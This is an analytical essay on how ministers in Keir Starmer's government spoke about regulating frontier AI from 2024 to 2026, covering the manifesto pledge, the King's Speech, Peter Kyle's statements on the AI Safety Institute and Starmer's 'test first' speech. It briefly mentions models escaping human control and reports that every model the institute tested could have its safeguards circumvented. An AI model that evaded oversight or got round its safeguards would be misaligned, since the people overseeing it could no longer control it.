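# How ministers in Keir Starmer's government spoke about regulating frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

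## Who spoke for the government on AI, and what their words could commit it to

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but when Keir Starmer left office as prime minister on 20 July 2026, his government had still not published a bill to keep that promise. His ministers had by then turned to talking about testing the models first, going for growth and legislating on one harm at a time. Without a bill, readers have to judge what the government intended by what ministers said in speeches, to MPs and to newspapers. Some of those remarks limited what the government could do next, but many did not.

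### The speakers and their department

Starmer, Labour leader since 2020, became prime minister on 5 July 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI, and two technology secretaries ran it under him. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, held the post until the reshuffle of 5 September 2025, when Starmer moved him to the business department. Liz Kendall came from Work and Pensions to replace him and stayed until the government ended. Feryal Clark was Kyle's junior minister for AI, and Kanishka Narayan was Kendall's. Ministers share collective responsibility, so what any of them says in office counts as the government's position until someone corrects it.

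Rishi Sunak, Starmer's Conservative predecessor, set up DSIT in February 2023, and Andy Burnham, Starmer's Labour successor, abolished it on his second day as prime minister. Burnham merged it with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). A Chinese account of the break-up, 虎嗅网's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), reports that AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office and dates Kendall's departure to 20 July.

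The AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, was part of DSIT. Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it in November 2023, and within three months it had two dozen researchers by its own count (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers examine whether new models could help people plan cyber attacks or weapons, harm society, or behave in ways that might let them escape human control, and whether a determined user can break their safeguards.

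In AISI's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The paper gave AISI no power to demand a model, so it could test one before release only if the developer chose to hand it over.

### Frontier AI and the companies' promises

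For its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models at the time. This definition changes as the technology advances. That works for a summit but causes problems in a law, because a company has to know whether a duty applies to it.

At Bletchley the companies made the first of their voluntary commitments on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the text and lists ten industry participants, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In soft language, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, acknowledged that tests should take place before and after release, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. A week later ministers described the outcome more firmly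 in a written statement to Parliament, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They called it a "joint agreement" for models to undergo testing and welcomed commitments from companies to let AISI test models before deployment.

At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and each agreed to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models, with thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a company that could not keep a risk below its threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the deal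 in the same press release and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeats that report. It also records that when the magazine asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Politico's count comes from one newspaper and covers only the first six months, so it doesn't show whether the system worked later, but it does show that a promise went unkept without legal consequences for anyone.

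### The approach Labour inherited

The Conservatives had decided in a March 2023 white paper to regulate AI at the point of use. They set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. The government explained why this scheme was a poor fit for developers of general-purpose models in its February 2024 consultation response, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024).

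The explanation uses an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that a British software company has built on a foundation model from abroad. The model's developer trained it on biased employment data, so the tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. The law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable because it comes last in the chain, although it had the least chance of finding the fault. The law does not reach the model's developer. Because one model can underlie products in many sectors, a single flaw can cause the same problem across the whole economy, and no one regulator's remit covers it.

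DSIT conceded that countries would want binding rules if "voluntary measures are deemed incommensurate to the risk", and said it thought this could well happen. According to Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals binding safety requirements*, the government had not previously recognised that the voluntary commitments might fall short. DSIT also outlined how to identify the developers concerned, by combining the computing power used to train a model with its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

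But the Conservatives would consider legislating only if existing safeguards had become inadequate, if they had identified measures that would target the risk, if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would honour their voluntary promises, and if existing legal powers could not do the job. They also wanted to be confident that the new duties would not unduly dampen innovation and competition. These conditions could have justified a long delay. So when Labour promised a law, the parties no longer disagreed over the idea of binding rules for a few developers, but they did disagree over whether to commit to them yet.

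### How far each kind of statement binds a government

Only an Act of Parliament is legally binding, and it stays in force until Parliament repeals it, whoever is in office. That is why the phrase "statutory footing" matters. Labour used it both for turning the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties and for giving AISI a basis in statute. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reported that Kyle applied it to AISI in June 2024. An Act could do one without the other. For example, it could make AISI permanent without giving it the power to make companies hand over a model.

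Any commitment short of an Act binds a government only through the political damage of breaking it. Of these commitments, a manifesto pledge carries the most weight, because all of the party's MPs stood for election on it. It also helps a bill through Parliament, because under the Salisbury convention the House of Lords does not vote down at second reading a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. But the pledge does not oblige ministers to introduce a bill, and no court will order them to.

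The King's Speech is a stronger commitment, because the government uses it to list the bills it means to introduce in a single session, usually about a year. A listed bill can still fall, as the Tobacco and Vapes Bill in Sunak's 2023 speech did when he called the election, though Starmer revived it in his own speech. A government can also make a weaker commitment by stating an intention to legislate without naming a bill, as Starmer's government did on AI in July 2024.

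Ministers speak under stricter rules in Parliament than anywhere else. The Ministerial Code requires them to give MPs and peers accurate information and to correct mistakes at the earliest opportunity, and ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer to resign. These rules cover oral and written answers, formal statements and evidence to select committees. Written answers are short and officials draft them carefully, so a change of wording from one to the next is often deliberate. Committee evidence tends to reveal more because members can press a minister for an hour or longer and read back the minister's earlier remarks. The government also normally replies to the committee's report within two months.

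Statements to Parliament are therefore the best evidence of what policy is on a given day. They are much weaker evidence of what the government will do, because a forecast that turns out wrong does not breach the Code. In the 2023 written statement on Bletchley, ministers said they would publish their response to the white paper consultation "by the end of this year", but they published it on 6 February 2024. In it, they promised to publish an update on new duties for developers by the end of 2024, but they lost office that July.

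A speech to a summit or an industry group carries the minister's authority, but listeners have no right to ask follow-up questions, and ministers choose their emphasis to suit the audience. Such speeches indicate priorities fairly well but are a poor guide to detail.

An unattributed briefing, in which a newspaper learns of a plan from an unnamed source, is the weakest form of commitment, because ministers can deny it or let it lapse. Shortly before the King's Speech of July 2024, the Financial Times reported that Starmer planned to include an AI bill. The blogger Muffett quotes the article in *Starmer plans to introduce AI bill in King’s Speech*. The speech contained no such bill, though the report may well have been right about what people in government wanted that week.

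A new prime minister can undo any of these, even one from the same party. Starmer's government was rolling out a digital identity scheme across public services when Burnham took over, and Burnham scrapped it in his first week (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

### Four questions to put to a promise

A statement's weight depends on the setting in which it is made, and its wording determines what the government can be held to. The wording matters for what the speaker promises (a law, a consultation or a review), whom it would apply to, by when, and on what condition.

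In February 2024 Kyle said that a Labour government would introduce a "statutory code" legally requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. He wanted them to release all of it and to "tell us what they are testing for", as the Financial Times quoted him. Labour's June manifesto put its pledge on the "handful of companies" in the chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, directly after a plan for a Regulatory Innovation Office that would help regulators speed up approvals.

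The manifesto promised "binding" regulation, which another round of voluntary commitments, a consultation or a review would not satisfy. In practice it meant an Act, because no existing regulator had the remit to supervise these developers. But Labour did not specify what the companies would have to do. They might have to submit models for testing, report results, meet a safety standard or obtain a licence, any of which would count as binding regulation. Kyle's code was a smaller promise but a clearer one, because readers could tell what a company would have to hand over. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted the difference at the time in *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, which contrasts the earlier promise about safety data with a manifesto that "simply states" an intention to regulate.

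Labour also promised, in the same sentence of its manifesto, to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. That pledge describes the act to be outlawed, and once in office Kyle told MPs he would deliver it through amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* records. A deepfake ban is easier to pass for other reasons too, including that no large company lobbies against it, but the pledge was also specific enough for officials to start drafting a law from it, which "binding regulation" was not.

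The manifesto's wording suggests that regulation would fall on the developers of models rather than the businesses that use them, which departs from the point-of-use approach. Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted on the day of publication that the manifesto does not identify the "handful" of companies it means. The Bletchley text lists ten companies and the Seoul text sixteen, most of them foreign, so a law would have needed a threshold for deciding which companies it covered and a way to reach those abroad.

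The manifesto sets no deadline for the pledge. A manifesto covers a whole parliament, and the parliament elected in July 2024 can run until 2029, so on a strict reading the pledge was unfulfilled but not yet broken when Starmer resigned.

Labour also set no conditions for its law, which did not depend on further evidence of risk, the failure of the voluntary commitments, what other countries did or the effect on investment. The Conservatives had included several such conditions in their policy four months earlier, and Labour's omission of them was the clearest difference between the two parties' positions.

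## July to December 2024: a promised law for the most powerful models

Twelve days after taking office, the new government made a softer commitment to AI regulation in the King's Speech than Labour had made in its manifesto. In the manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, Labour promised to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" by introducing binding regulation on a handful of companies. On 17 July 2024 the King announced that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place duties on "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (UK government, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024).

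### What "seek" and "appropriate" loosened

AI was the only subject on which ministers promised in the speech to "seek" legislation. They could keep that promise by showing some effort, even if no law followed. Elsewhere in the speech they used "seek" for aims that were partly out of their hands, such as a security pact with the European Union or shorter hospital waiting times. For other laws they wrote "will legislate" or "a Bill will be introduced", including for employment rights in the sentence just before the one on AI. They had no need to be cautious about the votes, since Mark Ferguson of the law firm Pinsent Masons put Starmer's working majority at 180. Their caution must have come from doubt inside the government about what the law should contain or when it would be ready.

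The word "appropriate" left the contents of the law as open as they had been in the manifesto. The new wording also dropped "binding", which made little difference because requirements set by legislation are binding anyway. It was firmer in one respect, because it referred explicitly to "legislation", which "regulation" had only implied.

Labour's manifesto had referred to a "handful of companies", but the King's Speech referred to "those working to develop" the models. The King did not say how many there were, and the new wording might include a university or a company with nothing yet on the market. The manifesto sentence had also opened with safety, whereas the King gave no purpose for the AI law and mentioned it in a paragraph about making work pay.

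Ministers later presented the pledge as unchanged. In a government response on AI and cyber security of 3 February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), they wrote that they would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems, "as announced in the King's Speech". Neither "binding" nor "handful" was in the speech. The department had an interest in showing continuity, but its account suggests that ministers softened the wording to gain time, not because they had decided to abandon the pledge.

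### The missing bill

The official text usually gives a planned bill's title in square brackets after the sentence announcing it, but there is no title after the sentence on AI. The background notes, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), list forty bills and draft bills, including one on data and one on cyber security from Kyle's department, but none on AI. Ministers had therefore not publicly reserved any parliamentary time for AI, and had given MPs no outline of a bill to ask about. A law was still possible, since ministers also promised to restrict junk-food advertising without naming a bill.

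Kyle had quickly got a cyber security bill onto the list that month. He later told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he had asked the Leader of the House for it within a couple of days of a classified briefing on his first day (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). But that bill extended existing rules, and an AI law would have had none to extend.

Press reports and law firms' commentary are weak evidence that ministers pulled a finished AI bill at the last moment. The Financial Times had reported that a bill was coming, Euronews (2024) wrote that commentators had "widely predicted" it, and Pinsent Masons called it "widely anticipated". Taylor Wessing, in *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024), found it odd that AI legislation was in the speech but not in the notes. These sources show what outsiders expected, and outsiders would have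 been just as surprised if no draft had ever existed. Some also expected the wrong thing. Euronews had in mind a law like the EU's AI Act, which Labour had not promised.

The statements that followed fit an unfinished bill better. Nine days later Kyle promised to consult on proposals, and the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, later wrote in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that the government "is drafting an AI bill".

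Starmer said little about this himself and left the detail to Kyle. In his introduction to the notes he promised to "harness the power of artificial intelligence" and "look to strengthen safety frameworks", which the government could do with voluntary frameworks. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* quoted a firmer remark that July, that AI "must be within a regulated framework". Even that did not commit him to a new law, because the Conservatives could have described their five principles and existing regulators in the same words.

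### The statement of 26 July

Kyle supplied some of it in a written statement to MPs, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). Most of the statement was about growth, and it mentioned the law at the end. Kyle had appointed Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to recommend by September how Britain could build up its AI industry and use AI more widely. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise productivity by up to 1.5 per cent a year.

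In a formal statement to Parliament, Kyle dropped the speech's words "seek" and "appropriate" and wrote that the government had set out "its intention to legislate". The law would put AISI on a statutory footing with a permanent remit. He repeated the manifesto's narrow target, "the small number of developers of the most powerful AI models", and ruled out new rules for those who only use AI. Because the statement was formally made to Parliament, it was better evidence of policy than the speech it interpreted.

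But Kyle limited the proposals, saying they would focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". A company could reasonably take this to mean that the law would not apply to its current products. The limit also made the law even harder to draft, because officials would need a threshold that covered future models but excluded those already on sale.

Kyle also presented the law as good for business, since it would end "regulatory uncertainty for AI developers". But until the law passes, developers have less certainty than before, because they know that duties are coming but not what they are. Kyle's statement told MPs what would happen to AISI but named no duties for the companies, only repeating the word "requirements".

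The consultation was supposed to fill that gap, and Kyle promised to launch it "shortly", but he did not do so in 2024. On 5 June 2025, more than ten months later, a minister told Parliament that the government would "hope to launch a public consultation before the end of the year", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

### A bill with two parts

Kyle was more definite with technology companies, telling them that the law would not become a "Christmas tree bill", Computing reported. This is Westminster slang for a bill to which MPs and peers add amendments about whatever concerns them. Kyle had reason to worry about amendments, and in December he complained to MPs that peers had just tabled 230 of them to his Data (Use and Access) Bill. Limiting the AI bill to the most advanced models would keep out most of the amendments on copyright, jobs and other subjects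 that a general AI bill would have attracted, because Parliament's rules require amendments to be relevant to the bill.

Kyle wanted the bill only to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. He explained both aims to the Lords committee on 5 November, when Lord Strasburger asked about his priorities for the binding regulation promised in the manifesto. Kyle answered that the manifesto commitment "was to put on a statutory footing the voluntary code" that all the frontier labs had signed. The manifesto had not said that. It had left the rules unspecified, and Kyle chose ones the companies had already accepted, which was about the least he could have required of them.

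Even so, the bill would have stopped companies from turning AISI away, which they could do under the voluntary arrangement. Kyle told the peers that developers would be under "a compulsion" to hand over their models before release, for testing by "the relevant safety institute". He did not explain "relevant", but the word may have left room for an American company to go to the American institute instead.

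Kyle did not say what would happen if a model failed testing. Strasburger raised the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, that humans could lose control of it, and asked whether AISI would "have teeth to step in". Kyle talked about AISI's success, its statutory footing, the assessments he had ordered from other regulators and the need to work with other countries, but did not claim that AISI could stop or delay a release. Under the law as he described it, a developer would have had to hand over a dangerous model for testing but might then have been free to sell it.

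The law's effect would depend on which promises it made binding. Kyle kept referring to "the voluntary code", but there was no single code. After giving evidence to MPs on 3 December, he asked for a clarification to the transcript, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), to say he meant the commitments agreed at the AI safety summits. The Bletchley text is about testing, which was the only duty Kyle described. A law that also enforced the Seoul promises on risk thresholds could have blocked a model's release, although each company would have chosen its own threshold.

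Arm's-length status would have moved AISI out of DSIT and given it objectives set in statute. Kyle told the MPs that this would spare it "the rough and tumble of politics" and stop any minister playing games with it, "including me". This was a real concession by ministers, who could otherwise change the institute's name or priorities whenever they liked. But any power over companies would have had to come from the duty to submit models, not from the institute's independence.

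The bill would also have covered models only until their release. Allison Gardner, a Labour member of the committee, told Kyle she was seriously worried about the lack of attention to what happens afterwards. He replied that once a technology is in use, it is the responsibility of the regulators in each sector, whom he had told to assess how AI would affect their fields. This was the Conservatives' point-of-use approach, which left their own example of the biased recruitment tool unresolved.

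### A good code and a law within a year

On 6 November, the day after he met the peers, Kyle told the Financial Times' Future of AI summit that Britain would legislate against the risks of AI in the next year. He also said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", according to an extract from the newspaper's report in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*.

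Reports differ on how firm the deadline was. In the Financial Times extract, Kyle promises legislation within a year but also says he will present it to MPs "in the current parliament", which could run until 2029. Tech Monitor reported that he would present it in the current parliamentary session, so before the next King's Speech. Later accounts used the one-year deadline. In *UK AI policy developments and where next?* (2024), the law firm A&O Shearman expected a bill "within the year", and TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* later repeated the pledge in the same terms. That deadline comes from a remark Kyle made at a conference. He gave no date for the bill when he described it to the Lords committee the day before, or to the Commons committee four weeks later.

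His praise for the code was also in tension with the promise of a law. The Conservatives would legislate only if they doubted that companies would keep their promises, and by that test a working code was a reason to wait. Kyle avoided the difficulty by arguing from the power of the technology rather than the companies' behaviour. He told the peers that most people would expect something this powerful to have statutory conditions behind it. On 3 December he told MPs that nobody could "go on TV and justify" leaving it to a voluntary code among the companies themselves. There is a sound argument for putting a good arrangement into law before any company wants to leave it, since a company that keeps a voluntary promise this year can drop it next year.

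Kyle used the same argument to reassure the industry. "I am not changing the voluntary code itself," he told the MPs; he was "merely putting it on to a statutory footing". He said he was being so clear because the sector "might be listening". *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reported the message the next morning on MLex, a regulatory news service.

The two positions are consistent, but "merely" understated the change for developers that had not been giving AISI access to their models. Politico had counted three of them in April. Kyle had given a reason to legislate at some point, but not within a year. His reassurance also weakened the case for that timetable, because if the companies were already following the rules and the law would not change those rules, a delay would do little harm.

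### What Kyle told each audience

Outside the summit, Kyle mostly discussed the law when asked. He opened his evidence to the Lords committee with his priorities of research funding, growth, Clifford's plan and digital public services. He discussed the frontier AI law only late in the session, in reply to a question from Strasburger. On 20 November, the Labour MP Tony Vaughan asked him in the Commons how his department was ensuring that the most advanced models were safe. According to Parallel Parliament, Kyle mentioned AISI, an international review of the science and a new network of safety institutes that was meeting for the first time that day in San Francisco, but not the law he had promised two weeks earlier.

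On 3 December Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee, asked the minister what it should hold him to account for in six months. He named research that served national priorities, digital change in government and services that gave citizens more control, but not the AI bill. Oral answers are short, and he described the bill at length when Gardner asked about it later in the session. Still, if he expected to put it before MPs within the year, this was an obvious chance to say so.

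He stressed to companies how little would change, but spoke more about public trust to MPs and peers. He told the Lords committee that he had talked to Lord Sainsbury, a former science minister, about genetically modified crops, and had concluded that the government of the day lost the argument with the public and set British science back. People would not take up AI, he said, unless they believed it was safe. He also raised international competition with the Commons committee, saying that models built in America and Britain, "under liberal democracies", needed to "get there first", with safety included from the outset.

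Kyle praised AISI's researchers and offered them a permanent institution. He told MPs that the researchers were keeping up with the frontier labs' conceptual work and that the country should be proud of this. He also claimed more for their testing than they did, saying it made sure that "all the issues you can imagine are taken care of before deployment". AISI's founding paper had said that the institute would not certify any system as safe. Kyle did not correct his claim when he asked for seven corrections and clarifications to the transcript of that session.

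### The warning about losing control

Kyle's gravest warning about AI is often quoted in support of the promised law, but he gave it after this period and for another purpose. He said on 14 February 2025 that losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and that "it must be avoided at all costs" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He singled out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* correctly places the remarks at the Munich conference. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes his pre-election promise of a statutory footing and then has him "adding" a passage from Munich, so two remarks made about a year apart read like one argument.

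Kyle had been much milder in November 2024, when Strasburger put Hinton's fear to him directly. He congratulated Hinton on his Nobel Prize, said that the potential dangers "have to be taken very seriously" and added that there was "nothing inevitable" about how AI would develop. In Munich he was also franker about the evidence, saying that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks that got round its safeguards, and that the safeguards were not good enough. Eleven days before he spoke there, the government had repeated its promise of binding requirements for the companies that build these models, but Kyle did not mention them. He offered AISI's tests as the response to the danger and assured his audience that testing was "not a blocker to innovation".

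## January 2025: "test and understand AI before we regulate it"

Through the autumn of 2024 Starmer left Kyle to speak about the promised law. On 13 January 2025 he spoke about AI regulation himself, in a speech at University College London. The speech launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations on AI and growth. Starmer said Britain would test AI before regulating it, and he did not mention a bill.

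### The passage on regulation

Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, opened with a prison officer who had survived a stroke because doctors used AI to find the blood clot. He spent most of the speech on jobs, investment and public services, and came to regulation last in a list of offers to technology companies, after faster planning permission, grid connections, a national data library and a twentyfold increase in public computing power. "But perhaps most importantly of all," he said, Britain would be "pro-growth and pro-innovation" in its regulation.

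He said he knew that other countries took different approaches, but Britain was "now in control of our regulatory regime", a reference to leaving the EU, and would "go our own way". The government would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", to ensure that "when we do it, it is proportionate and grounded in the science". He then offered business "political stability" and ended by telling "those at the frontier of AI capabilities" that Britain wanted to be "the best state partner for you anywhere in the world".

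In the King's Speech six months earlier, ministers had used a similar description for the developers they meant to place duties on. Starmer now addressed the same companies as investors he hoped to win, and he had already cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's London offices as proof of the city's appeal. He took the phrase "best state partner" from Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which used it to argue for working closely with frontier developers and building up British ones, partly so that Britain could influence the technology's values, safety and governance. Starmer put it at the end of a passage on regulation, where it sounded more like a promise to treat the companies well.

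Starmer's offer of stability was hard to reconcile with his plan to wait. A government that intends to regulate at some unstated point cannot promise stable rules, even if it can promise stable politics. Kyle had told MPs in his July 2024 statement that the law would end uncertainty for developers, and postponing it would prolong that uncertainty. Starmer may have seen the difficulty, since he introduced the offer with "But at the same time".

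He had gone a little further in that morning's Financial Times, writing that Britain need not "walk down a US or an EU path" and would "test AI long before we regulate" (quoted by AFP in The Guardian Nigeria's *British PM vows AI will usher in ‘golden age’*, 2025). Most readers would have concluded that no law was close, though he could have meant only that testing should start early, as it already had. Two months before, Kyle had told the Financial Times's conference to expect a law within a year.

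AFP also reported weak growth, rising borrowing costs and a falling pound, which help to explain the emphasis. At the launch, Starmer announced £14 billion of private investment from Vantage Data Centers, Nscale and Kyndryl. None of the three builds frontier models, so a law like the one Kyle had described would not have applied to them. The reassurance about regulation was more useful to the companies that Starmer still hoped to attract.

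### What remained of the promise

Starmer's phrase "when we do it" implied that regulation would come. This kept to Labour's position, whereas the Conservatives had said they would legislate if certain conditions were met. It would be unfair to say that he had withdrawn the manifesto pledge.

But Starmer left out nearly every detail that would have let a reader check whether he was keeping the promise. The manifesto had used the words "binding" and "handful of companies", the King's Speech had mentioned "legislation", and Kyle had given a rough date. Starmer repeated none of these. He spoke of "AI" in general instead of the most powerful models, and mentioned law only in the phrase "the rule of law", in a remark about British values.

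Taken literally, Starmer's sentence was also out of date, because British regulators were already applying their rules to AI in their own sectors. It makes sense only if "regulate" means introducing new rules, and he did not say whether he meant the narrow frontier law or something wider, so companies selling recruitment software and companies training frontier models could both have felt reassured.

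Unlike the manifesto, he also made regulation conditional on the government first testing and understanding AI. An institute can schedule tests and report the results, but understanding is a matter of degree, and Starmer did not say who would decide when the government understood enough. Opponents of almost any bill could also argue that it was not "proportionate" or "grounded in the science", though hardly anyone would object to those standards themselves.

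### Safety and the "far bigger risk"

Earlier in the speech, Starmer accepted that such rapid change could be worrying, "particularly when experts warn about safety risks", and said the last government had been right to set up AISI. His government would build on it, and Britain would lead an international safety test later that month. He promised that "we will make sure this technology is safe", but the only means he mentioned were that test and AISI, which had no power to make companies do anything.

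He then criticised the Conservatives, saying "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". The criticism was only partly fair. Alan Mak, the Conservative technology spokesman, told MPs that afternoon that his party had also set up a government unit to build AI tools and backed a new supercomputer. Kyle replied that the money for the supercomputer "never existed".

Starmer's choice of criticism also shows how the debate had moved. When Labour took office, its unconditional promise of a law divided the parties on frontier AI. Starmer now criticised the Conservatives for doing too little to make the technology work for working people. He could have criticised them for founding a testing institute without giving it any powers, and promised to supply those powers. On the timing of regulation he sounded much like the Conservative government, which had said in February 2024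 that it would "not rush to legislate" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models*, 2024).

Starmer's best-known remark on risk was about public services, where he said "fears of a small risk" too often led people to miss a huge opportunity. He said "the far bigger risk" was that "if we don't go for it", Britain would be left behind by those who did. Markson (2025), in *A ‘restless and relentless’ government*, reported the remark in that context for an audience of civil servants. The remark is easy to misuse out of context, because Starmer was not comparing economic decline with the loss of human control over AI.

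In his plan, Clifford judged the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing to be "much greater than the risks from the opposite". But he was arguing for investment, and neither man claimed that the drawbacks of a law on frontier AI would outweigh its benefits.

### The frontier law in the plan and the response

Clifford gave the government two pieces of advice on regulation that were in tension. He called Britain's "pro-innovation approach" a source of strength compared with more regulated countries and wanted ministers to preserve it. But in recommendation 23, on funding AISI, he wrote that it was "essential to act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". His reason was that clear rules give companies the confidence to invest.

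He asked that any regulation preserve "the capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built, but he did not say that the rules should be binding. His request suggested a light-touch law, since companies that had been giving AISI access voluntarily might help it less if compelled.

DSIT marked recommendation 23 "Agree" in the government's response, published alongside the plan. It wrote that it "will consult on proposed legislation" to provide regulatory certainty and protect people from the "critical risks" that the "next generation" of the most powerful models could bring. It also planned to make AISI a statutory body. DSIT listed spring 2025 as the delivery date for the recommendation.

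This was the most specific commitment on frontier law that the government published that day. DSIT specified which models it concerned, what would happen next and by what season. But the next step was a consultation, and DSIT gave no date for a bill. It did not use the word "binding" or mention the handful of companies, and it put growth before protection in describing the law's purpose. Its reference to the "next generation" of models also repeated Kyle's earlier limit to the AI systems "of tomorrow and not today".

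The commitment was hard to find because DSIT placed it in a long table of replies to the recommendations. In the main text, under the heading "Regulation", DSIT wrote only that the government "will set out its approach on AI regulation", and then discussed copyright. Starmer did not mention the frontier law in his foreword either.

In the speech Starmer promised to take forward all of Clifford's recommendations. He therefore committed the government both to clarify the rules for frontier models quickly and to understand AI before regulating it. The consultation, which Starmer did not mention, could have reconciled these commitments. DSIT would have explained its proposed rules in the spring, and AISI would have continued testing while companies and researchers responded. "Test first" would then have described a temporary stage of work.

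### Kyle in the Commons

Kyle made a statement to MPs that afternoon. Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, gives the statement and all his replies. He did not contradict Starmer, but he did not repeat the sentence about testing first. He also did not mention the consultation, the plan to make AISI a statutory body or any duties for developers.

His written statement of the same day, UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), does not mention a frontier law either. In July 2024 he had announced that law, and promised a consultation on it, in a written statement about the same plan. The January statement presents frontier AI companies as businesses to support. A new government team would help Britain's "national champions" among them get computing power, data and talent.

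Kyle was emphatic but vague about safety. He told the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins that the government must have "safety assured from the outset", and called this a commitment. This is hard to reconcile with Starmer's speech, because a government that does not yet understand a technology cannot assure anyone that it is safe. The two positions are consistent only if AISI's tests count as that assurance, but AISI did not certify models as safe.

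Warinder Juss, a Labour MP, asked Kyle what specific steps he would take to make AI safe "in every possible way". Kyle mentioned AISI's work, the data bill then before Parliament and his wish for departments to publish the algorithms they use. He did not raise the frontier law, though the question was a natural opening for it.

Nearly forty MPs questioned Kyle, and none asked about the bill. Mak wanted him to rule out alignment with the EU on AI. Others asked about copyright, energy, the cancelled supercomputer in Edinburgh or whether their constituencies could host one of the new AI growth zones. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, talked about business confidence, although three days earlier the government had promised her committee a law on frontier AI.

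### The same week in Parliament

The government made that promise in its reply to a report on AI by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which published the reply on Friday 10 January as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The government agreed that specific AI legislation was required, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would consult "shortly" on a "highly targeted" law to "establish binding requirements on the handful of companies" building the most powerful systems, as quoted in Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. The reply included all the terms that Starmer left out the following Monday.

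On Wednesday DSIT again confirmed, in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), that it intended to introduce "new, binding requirements on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. On Thursday, according to Hansard, the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers that the government would place "binding requirements" on those developers. He did not give a timeline for the bill when Lord Markham, a Conservative, asked for one.

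Starmer's speech therefore did not change policy. Within a week, ministers had told Parliament three times that a binding law was coming. But these statements are weaker evidence that anyone was pressing ahead with a bill, because officials were probably reusing an agreed line. The Wednesday answer closely follows what a minister had told the Lords in November (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

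Outsiders drew different conclusions about whether to expect new rules, depending on what they had read. The Associated Press story *Britain's PM unveils AI strategy, vows to rip up red tape*, carried by ABC News, reported that the government would rely on existing regulators "instead of drawing up a new set of rules" like the EU's, and quoted Starmer on testing AI before regulating it. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, who had worked through the documents, told clients in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* to expect draft legislation on the critical risks of frontier AI.

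### "Test first" as an argument

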